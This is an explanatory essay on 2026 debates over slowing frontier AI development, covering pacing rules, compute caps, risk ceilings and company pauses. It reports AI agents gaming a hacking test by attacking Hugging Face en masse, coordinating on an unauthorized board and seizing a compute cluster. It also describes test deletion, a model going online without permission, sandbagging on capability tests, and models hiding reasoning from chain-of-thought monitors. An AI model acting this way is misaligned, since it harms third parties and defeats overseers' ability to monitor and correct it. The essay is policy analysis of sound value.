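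The same reasoning applies between companies, but the premise that a rival would be worse is harder to defend there, because each frontier developer can believe that the others are less careful, and they can't all be right.

### What Beijing says

In his September essay, Amodei asked for global coordination but also told Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". China's commerce ministry rejected his plan within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run *Global Times* quoted Chinese experts who saw little difference between Amodei and his American opponents (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). They argued that both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, and that the major economies should coordinate instead.

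China has supported cooperation in general terms. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American national security think tank, notes that China's 2025 action plan called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI, but expresses skepticism about the regulations China proposes. These statements do not commit China to slowing its own labs.

Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China to encourage a deal that binds both sides. In the stag hunt table, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side and mutual racing −0.5. If China valued permanent second place at −1, it would prefer to race, even if it fully agreed with Amodei about the danger.

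In mid-September, with Trump and Xi due to meet, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two presidents but also against ruling them out.

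## The case for slowing down

Fear of rivals is a reason not to slow down alone, but it leaves open whether a slowdown would be worthwhile if the rivals joined in. The case for one depends on four claims:

1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control it.
2. With more time, researchers could make AI safer.
3. Developers and governments would use the time for that purpose.
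4. The delay would do less harm than the risk it removed.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, then anyone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those cases. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.

### The Hugging Face incident

Both reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down bear on the first claim. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, though METR later dated the speedup at Anthropic to October 2025.

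The other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings in late August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that early accounts had blamed (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, trying to work out how to get past a hacking test. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a pro-innovation think tank, add that the agents took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

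The agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, not to carry out a larger plan of their own. They resemble, in that respect, the coding agent that deletes the tests it can't pass, except that hundreds of them were helping one another. Amodei was struck by how some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents did keep to one limit by not trying to trick people into giving them access. Their training had evidently taught them some rules but not the reasons for them.

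Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess about capabilities, and he gives no calculation for it. He also denies that this was only OpenAI's problem, because Anthropic and others have had similar, less serious incidents. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm.

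### Pachocki on alignment and monitoring

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to become harder to control. In *An Alien Mind*, he explains that developers can train a model to behave well in situations they anticipate, but more capable models will face situations nobody anticipated. Developers currently use two kinds of alignment training, and both can fail in those situations.

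One way to make a model behave well is to reward good behavior while it learns to achieve goals. This often works well, but it depends on how many situations the training covers. Another way is to build on the good behavior a model can pick up from human writing, for instance by choosing its training texts carefully. But if the developer then trains the model hard enough on very difficult goals, the model can learn to steer its good-sounding thoughts toward whatever achieves the goal.

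Developers therefore need a way to monitor their models. OpenAI mainly does this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that its models write out as they work. It tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the models have no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki writes that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

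This is some of the best evidence that control is falling behind, because here control is getting worse in absolute terms. Alignment has improved in some ways, and Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can measure capability and control on the same scale, so whether control is falling behind is partly a matter of judgment. Still, Pachocki sees far more of the internal evidence than outsiders do, and a slowdown would constrain his work.

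OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after it released Astra, and on the same day as its figures on how much work its research agents were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, thought the figures counted against the essay. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he does not think the field as a whole should greatly speed up.

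He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he adds that this can't become an excuse for recklessness. The argument works better for computer security than for biology. A developer can use a new model to find and fix security holes before attackers get anything as good. But Fist and Khan point out that defenses against an engineered virus might not arrive in time. In that case, faster progress would give defenders less time to prepare.

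### Whether to slow down before the evidence is clear

Fist and Khan examined three claims they found implicit in the July letter from AI company employees: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that it makes sense to build the option to slow down. They found rapid improvement in the skills research requires, but unclear evidence on how much AI was speeding up progress overall. They wrote this before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

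They considered the dangers plausible but hard to evaluate. If automation sped up progress enough, jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos could come every week or even every day. Companies usually use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so faster progress would also widen the gap between a company's internal models and those available to everyone else.

Fist and Khan therefore want the government to prepare for a slowdown now, without starting one. The white paper that Olson describes, whose authors include Pachocki and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, gives a reason to prepare before the danger is obvious. In one of its scenarios, AI makes a year's worth of progress in weeks. The authors concede that limits on compute, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent this. If it did happen, governments would hardly have time to set up a new agency.

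### How much safety a year or two would buy

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that the models were too weak for researchers to do much with the extra time. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei does not say how much two more years would lower the risk. In Nick Bostrom's model of launch timing, that depends on how fast safety research reduces it. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, two years would lower it only to about 16 percent. If research removes half each year, two years would lower it to 5 percent. So Amodei's claim requires safety research to be very productive.

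Other people who work on alignment are less hopeful. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies' broadly similar plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that alignment was probably solvable, but that he did not expect anyone to solve it in time.

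*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, partly because Lifland's goal is stricter than Amodei's. Getting from 20 percent to 1 percent would take more than four years if research halved the risk each year, and about 28 years if research cut it by 10 percent each year. So even if Amodei's optimism about research is justified, the risk would still be well above that goal after two years.

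These examples assume that safety research continues at the same pace during a slowdown, which isn't guaranteed. Pachocki notes that past advances in alignment and monitoring were closely tied to advances in AI generally. For example, researchers could not read a model's chain of thought until there were models that reasoned in writing. A complete halt might therefore make safety research less productive.

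Carlsmith favors a series of checks over one long pause. Developers would continue safety research, including research done by AI, and could build the next, more capable system once they had shown that doing so was safe enough. This approach fits Pachocki's observation better than a halt does, but it requires reliable tests at every stage, and, as Pachocki explains, one of the main tests is getting worse.

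### "Pause to do what?"

Dwarkesh Patel put this question to Bernie Sanders after the senator called for an immediate pause and a ban on superintelligence. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel thought a pause could even make an AI takeover more likely. The most concrete answer came ten weeks later, on Patel's own podcast.

Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and at significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also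 gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, these figures imply that the chance of a takeover would be well over 30 percent if it arrived. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

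Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take months at least, possibly 6 to 12.

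His reasoning also bears on Bostrom's advice to speed up first and pause once a system capable of superintelligence exists. If a rival had stolen the system by then, the rival could keep developing it, and the original developer would feel pressure to continue too. Pausing now to improve security would keep a later pause possible.

This use of the time has a fairly clear end, and success doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. But the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, so a 12-month pause could use up the whole American lead. Christiano answers that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, though he admits that few people share his view.

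Better security would not make AI systems aligned. Christiano thinks that no current approach gives people better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and that the plan is essentially to hope that AI solves the problem during the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well.

People also disagree about what a company's staff should do during a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else pauses. Fist and Khan would encourage companies to redirect people and compute to safety research and to applying AI in other fields. They argue that slowing the automation of AI research in this way need not slow innovation overall. Reassigning staff is a good answer to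 the complaint that a pause would leave everyone idle, but people who are good at making models more capable won't necessarily be good at alignment.

### Karpf on who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that the companies would use the time well if they controlled it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

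Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, he writes, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

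Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei had already asked governments to make the other frontier companies admit evaluators. In his November essay, he also wanted the government to be able to block the training and release of dangerous models. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, which partly addresses the worry about money, but a law requiring evaluators would not by itself close the gap in pay.

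None of this counts against slowing down. Karpf wants less trust in companies and more enforcement by the state. But he published this three days after the US president called the danger a hoax.

### What a delay would cost

Carlsmith weighs a delay much as Bostrom does. He uses a yearly death rate of about 0.75 percent, and puts humanity's risk of another existential catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he concludes, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI enough. The reduction needed ranges from about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's future to about 1 percentage point for someone who cares only about people now alive.

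If the risk is 20 percent, research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year easily meets this standard at first, but each further year removes less. Carlsmith therefore criticizes advocates who would pause AI until there is a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus.

Carlsmith's estimate is for an ideal slowdown that people can start and end sensibly. Real slowdowns could do harm in other ways. He worries most that enforcing a slowdown internationally would concentrate too much power in one country or coalition, and he also fears democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He still supports trying, and thinks even limited success could help a lot.

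Some critics fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge flow of investment, that a pause would scare off investors who might be very hard to win back, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk. But chips would keep improving during a pause, which makes a long delay more plausible than a permanent one. At Carlsmith's rates, a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of about 7 percent of people now alive and an extra 1 percent risk of some other existential catastrophe. That would be serious, but Christiano's estimate of the risk from AI in a single year is higher than either number.

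Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the costs of slowing too much are minuscule compared with the costs of slowing too little. She also finds it strange to worry that people would forget about a technology this valuable. This second point is more convincing than her claim about costs, since 7 percent of the world's population is over 500 million people.

Others think the danger is less immediate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AIs are mostly nice to people. Yet Erdil agreed that the world needs a plan. If an explosion had a 20 percent chance of happening, and a 30 percent chance of leading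 to a takeover if it did, the overall risk would be 6 percent. A year's delay that cut the risk from 6 percent to 5 would meet even Carlsmith's stricter standard. Someone who trusted future AIs more would put the chance of a takeover after an explosion much lower than 30 percent, and might then see little reason to wait.

### Slowing down or stopping

Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, and Häggström replies, "You need to stop the car!" After Anthropic offered to wait only 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

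The case for slowing AI development rather than stopping it depends on getting a warning early enough to stop before AI becomes uncontrollable. The Hugging Face incident was such a warning, and it came while the damage was still small. But there may be no warning next time if models get better at hiding their intentions or improve several times between checks.

Amodei replies in his November essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the benefits of AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying this, whatever its competitors do. One company may not be able to cause much delay, since the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

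Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

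## Ways to slow development: waiting periods, risk ceilings, compute rules and pauses

Amodei, Lifland and Häggström would all slow AI down, but in very different ways. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve. As a result, opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

### Pacing, speed limits, pauses and bans

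In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, uses a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing AI development. Pausing is like stepping on the brakes, while pacing is like not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch the engine off.

| | What it restricts | What triggers it | What ends it |
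|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | How fast frontier capabilities improve | A judgment that safety work can't keep up, or a set risk threshold | Nothing in particular; the permitted rate changes with the risk |
| Speed limit | The use of new AI to build better AI | Each new frontier model | A set number of days, until the next model |
| Pause | All work that makes frontier models more capable | A date, an incident or a level of capability | A date or a condition, such as better security |
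| Ban | Building AI above some level of capability | A law or treaty taking effect | Only a decision to repeal it |

A speed limit is one way of pacing, but Amodei lists the two separately in his plan for a law, where he uses "pacing the frontier" for a narrower rule. That rule would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, also describes pacing as an if-then rule. Companies would get incentives to redirect resources only once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold.

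The line between a pause and a ban is blurry. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) calls for an international ban on building powerful AI until there is a science of how to build it safely. Because this ban has a condition for ending, it is a pause by the definitions above, although it could last for decades.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes a law that would bar a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model from using it to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The new model can still do safety and security work during the wait. Parekh (2026), in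 *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

A rule like this has to specify when the wait starts and which models it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out one version:

1. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a hash of each one it wants to use, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact numbers.
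2. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. When the days are up, the company's staff and agents can start using it. The hash lets the auditor confirm that it is the same model that waited.

The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Otherwise, a developer could split one large improvement into many small ones and never have to wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

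The developer may keep training the model while its checkpoints wait. If the waiting period also blocked further training, annawang thinks developers would hand over fewer checkpoints for testing and would finish the wait with better algorithms they had not yet used.

The easiest way to evade Anthropic's version would be to label capability research as safety research. Much research is both, such as finding out why a model ignores instructions. Anthropic's version exempts all safety work, not only testing, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how honestly the company classifies its own projects.

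### How much time a wait would buy

Häggström estimates how much delay the 14-day offer would add. If Anthropic is six model generations away from an AI it can no longer stop, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Waits of 60 days would add 360 days, and waits of 90 days would add 540. Häggström warns that six generations may be a gross overestimate. With three, the delays would be half as long.

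The real delay is probably much shorter, because research continues during the wait with the previous model. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses only 20 days. Over six generations, it loses 120 days instead of 360. With 14-day waits, it would lose 28 days instead of 84. It loses even less if it would have spent part of the wait testing the model anyway.

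Two simulations give similar results:

| Wait | Häggström's sum | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | 126 days (for 60) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and Lifland's analysis both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, and he calls his results medians of wide distributions. Still, the reason for the small delay doesn't depend on the details of the model. Gould and Bostock point out that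 this rule would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

The wait would matter more if AI began to improve much faster. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time. With a 60-day wait, at most about six models a year could each help build the next. While new models arrive every few months, the wait delays each generation by some weeks. If automated research could otherwise produce a better model every week, the wait would cut the rounds of self-improvement from 52 a year to six, although each round might then bring a larger gain.

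### A nine-month lag

In August, Lifland and colleagues spent most of a week working out rules the US government could impose on American companies. They were confident that strict pacing should start by roughly the time companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI, but they disagreed about whether it should start immediately.

Their simplest rule is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The other rules allow development to continue. One, a much longer version of Amodei's wait, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

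This would probably reverse the usual order, in which a company uses its best model internally before the public gets it. Customers would have each model for months before it worked on its successors, giving outsiders time to find its faults. The lag would also delay when an AI capable of sabotaging research or aligning the next model to itself would get the chance. People who doubt that there will be runaway self-improvement have less reason to object, because the rule would slow progress only a little if AI isn't speeding up research much.

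To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company could disguise research as testing, monitoring or safety work. Lifland and colleagues would like to exempt those uses, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

Westover prefers a six-month lag, which would keep the models used for AI research six months behind the frontier, or a freeze, which would bar the use of any model made after January 2026 for AI research. A freeze gets stricter over time because the permitted models fall further behind the frontier.

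### Minimum shares of compute

Another of the August proposals lets companies use any model but limits the compute they can use to improve it. They would have to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to running models for outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Lifland and colleagues assume that some of the safety work would also improve capabilities, about as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to capability research would.

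Companies required to reserve compute for safety research could cheat by using it for capability research. Auditors would find it hard to tell the two apart, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on that compute, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then pay for the research and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies would also avoid using their best models and methods in safety experiments, for fear of giving them away, which might make the research less useful. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest reserving 5 percent of compute for safety at first and raising the share once the publication rules work.

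By November, others in the group had turned this into a single cap on capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

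Companies could get around the cap by hiding jobs, misreporting them or training new models on their conversations with customers. In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of a company's total compute, one under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent, and one limited to 5 percent under the August plan might be using 11 percent.

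Because the limit is a percentage, the amount of compute it allows grows with a company's total, even if everyone is honest. If a company's compute doubled every 10 months, like the power capacity of the largest AI data center, 15 percent of it would be as much after about 21 months as 64 percent is today. One of Westover's options avoids this by fixing the limit at a tenth of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly suggests a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

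The economist Li Gan (2026) questions whether compute for safety research should come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a rule that takes it from customers instead and gives it to safety research early on. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers that chance to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The best rule in the comparison that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on extra compute quickly producing useful safety knowledge. If safety research depends more on time or on researchers' ideas, slowing capabilities would probably help more than Gan's model suggests.

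A cap on AI R&D compute works immediately, while a deployment lag slows progress more at high levels of capability, where the danger is greater. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as equally good or slightly better, and would ideally have both.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

Waits and compute shares slow everyone down, whether or not a particular project is dangerous. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the ideal rule would limit the risk itself. It would work like this:

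1. The government appoints several outside assessors with access to each company like an employee's.
2. The company gives them a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that what it plans to do is safe enough.
3. Each assessor estimates the chance that the company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe.
4. If the weighted average is above the ceiling, perhaps 1 percent a month, the company has to change its plans.

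To stay under a risk ceiling, a company might plan what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or name someone with the power to shut down a misbehaving model. It might also choose a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. Under a simple cap on compute, that design would only put the company further behind its competitors.

The 1 percent threshold comes from the group's example in which regulation lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk per month, the total reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. But the dangerous period in that example lasts 18 months even at full speed. Stretching it to three years without going above 40 percent would require each company to average just under half a percent per month. Lifland and colleagues call even their own threshold "enormously high". American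 aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate.

No one can measure these risks well, so a company could exceed the risk ceiling by persuading the assessors. It could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, though Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on those skills. They also worry that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute limit that applies equally to every company.

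Three months later, Westover argued on the group's own blog against relying on safety cases for now, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With so much pressure to continue, assessors would probably approve dangerous models. Westover added that a rule against dangerous deployments would not stop a rival from stealing the algorithms and building the model itself. The rule would also give companies a reason to avoid the tests most likely to show bad behavior.

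This is also an objection to Amodei's capability thresholds, because somebody has to judge whether safety has improved enough to match the new capabilities. Cruder rules look better while that judgment is so unreliable, even though they will sometimes delay harmless work.

### Pauses that companies have already made

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement.

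OpenAI's second pause went further. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The pause did not cover weaker models or those customers were already using. It had a clear trigger and led to specific improvements in how OpenAI contains its models, but these did not address why the model went online when it shouldn't have.

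Anthropic postponed pretraining until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The company did not stop research on better algorithms, and its existing models could still help with it, apart from the new 14-day wait.

The delay may change very little, because the research that continues in the meantime should make the later training run more productive. Lifland's simulation suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The delay's benefit will depend mostly on the security and alignment work Anthropic finishes by January.

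Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Parekh. The pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't slow self-improvement, because the company can still use the models itself. It also widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what outsiders can examine.

### Compute overhang

Data center construction can continue during a halt in AI research. If compute keeps growing while nobody may use it to improve AI, progress could jump when the halt ends, a problem known as compute overhang. If compute doubled every 10 months, a developer would have four times as much after a 20-month halt. It could then quickly train a much larger model or run four times as many automated AI researchers.

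An overhang shortens the delay from a halt. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms, and that during the halt companies keep building data centers but stop all work on algorithms. After 20 months, the new data centers would allow 10 months' worth of progress almost at once. The halt would then have delayed AI by 10 months instead of 20, and the sudden jump would leave little time to study the systems in between. If companies went on improving their algorithms on paper or in small experiments, the jump would be larger. Leicht considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position.

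Short halts create little overhang. At the same rate of growth, Anthropic's compute would grow by about 10 percent during its six-week halt. Rules that slow development without stopping it can also create an overhang. If a company limited to using 5 percent of its compute for capability research could suddenly return to 64 percent, that research would get about 13 times as much compute. Amodei's waiting period creates very little overhang, because the chips stay in use and the newest model can join the research within a few months, but it also provides the least extra time.

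Lifland and colleagues call the spare compute "dry tinder" and worry about it mainly under international agreements, which could last for years. They estimate that an American slowdown could last only about a year before China caught up, so less spare compute would build up. A government could also end a halt by raising the limits gradually, but this works only if the rules are still in force, so it wouldn't help if an agreement collapsed.

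If a pause drove investors away, as wolajacy fears, companies would build fewer data centers and there would be less spare compute. Rules that send most compute to paying customers are less likely to scare investors off because revenue keeps coming in, but that revenue also lets the overhang grow.

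## The case for enhancing humans first

One proposal is to use a long pause in AI development to make people smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, think this is the most promising thing to do once development has stopped. Supporters hope that enhanced people would solve alignment, keep pace with AI and govern better, though each of these goals would require a different kind of program.

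### How much smarter, and how many people

Solving alignment calls for the largest gain in intelligence. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the blogger TsviBT, who works on enhancement, aims for many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. At 15 points per standard deviation, that would be an IQ of about 205, though no test is reliable that high. If ability follows a bell curve that far out, roughly one person in a trillion reaches this level, so we would expect to find one only in a population about a hundred times the world's present size. Alignment would require only enough enhanced people to staff a research field, so the rest of humanity could stay as it is.

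Enhancement could let humans keep pace with AI only if AI stopped advancing or slowed to a speed that biology can match. Elon Musk has given keeping pace with AI as a reason for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Most people would have to take part, since otherwise the majority would lose their influence to AI or to an enhanced few, and they would have to keep improving as fast as AI does. Developers release several models a year and can copy each one cheaply, while a person takes about 20 years to grow up. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, an essay in favor of enhancement, adds that brains are hard to enlarge and that the human gene pool contains a limited number of useful variants.

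Better government might require much less enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which is about human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk (X-risk), TsviBT argues that most people don't want anyone to build superhuman AI, and that widely available enhancement would make this majority better at restraining the minority who try. A reader of the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, guessed that an average gain of only 20 or 30 IQ points might noticeably improve how people cope with problems like alignment.

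| Job | How much smarter | How many people | What AI development must do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment | About seven standard deviations above the mean | A research field | Stop, probably for decades |
| Keep pace with AI | As much as AI improves | Most of humanity | Stop, or slow to a human pace |
| Govern better | Perhaps 20 to 30 IQ points | A large share of voters and officials | Wait until they grow up |

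A broad enhancement program could also produce some extreme talent. If everyone in the world gained 20 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 21. Assuming the same bell curve, about 60 people would reach 205, or about 2,300 if everyone gained 30 points. But the program would have to enhance nearly everyone to produce a few thousand researchers at that level.

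Smarter people might also weaken the motive for building superintelligence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that if science and medicine were already advancing very quickly, there would be much less reason to risk everything on superhuman AI. This would answer the part of Nick Bostrom's case for an early launch that relies on AI to cure aging.

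### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It comes down to four premises:

1. Alignment is solvable in principle, but today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
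2. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might solve it, if there were many of them and they had years or decades.
3. These people would share the basic motives of the rest of us, and we could follow their reasoning. Neither is true of a superintelligent machine.
4. They could not win a race against an AI industry that kept going.

They conclude that governments should shut down frontier AI development while people invest far more in enhancement. Their institute has drafted an international treaty for the shutdown.

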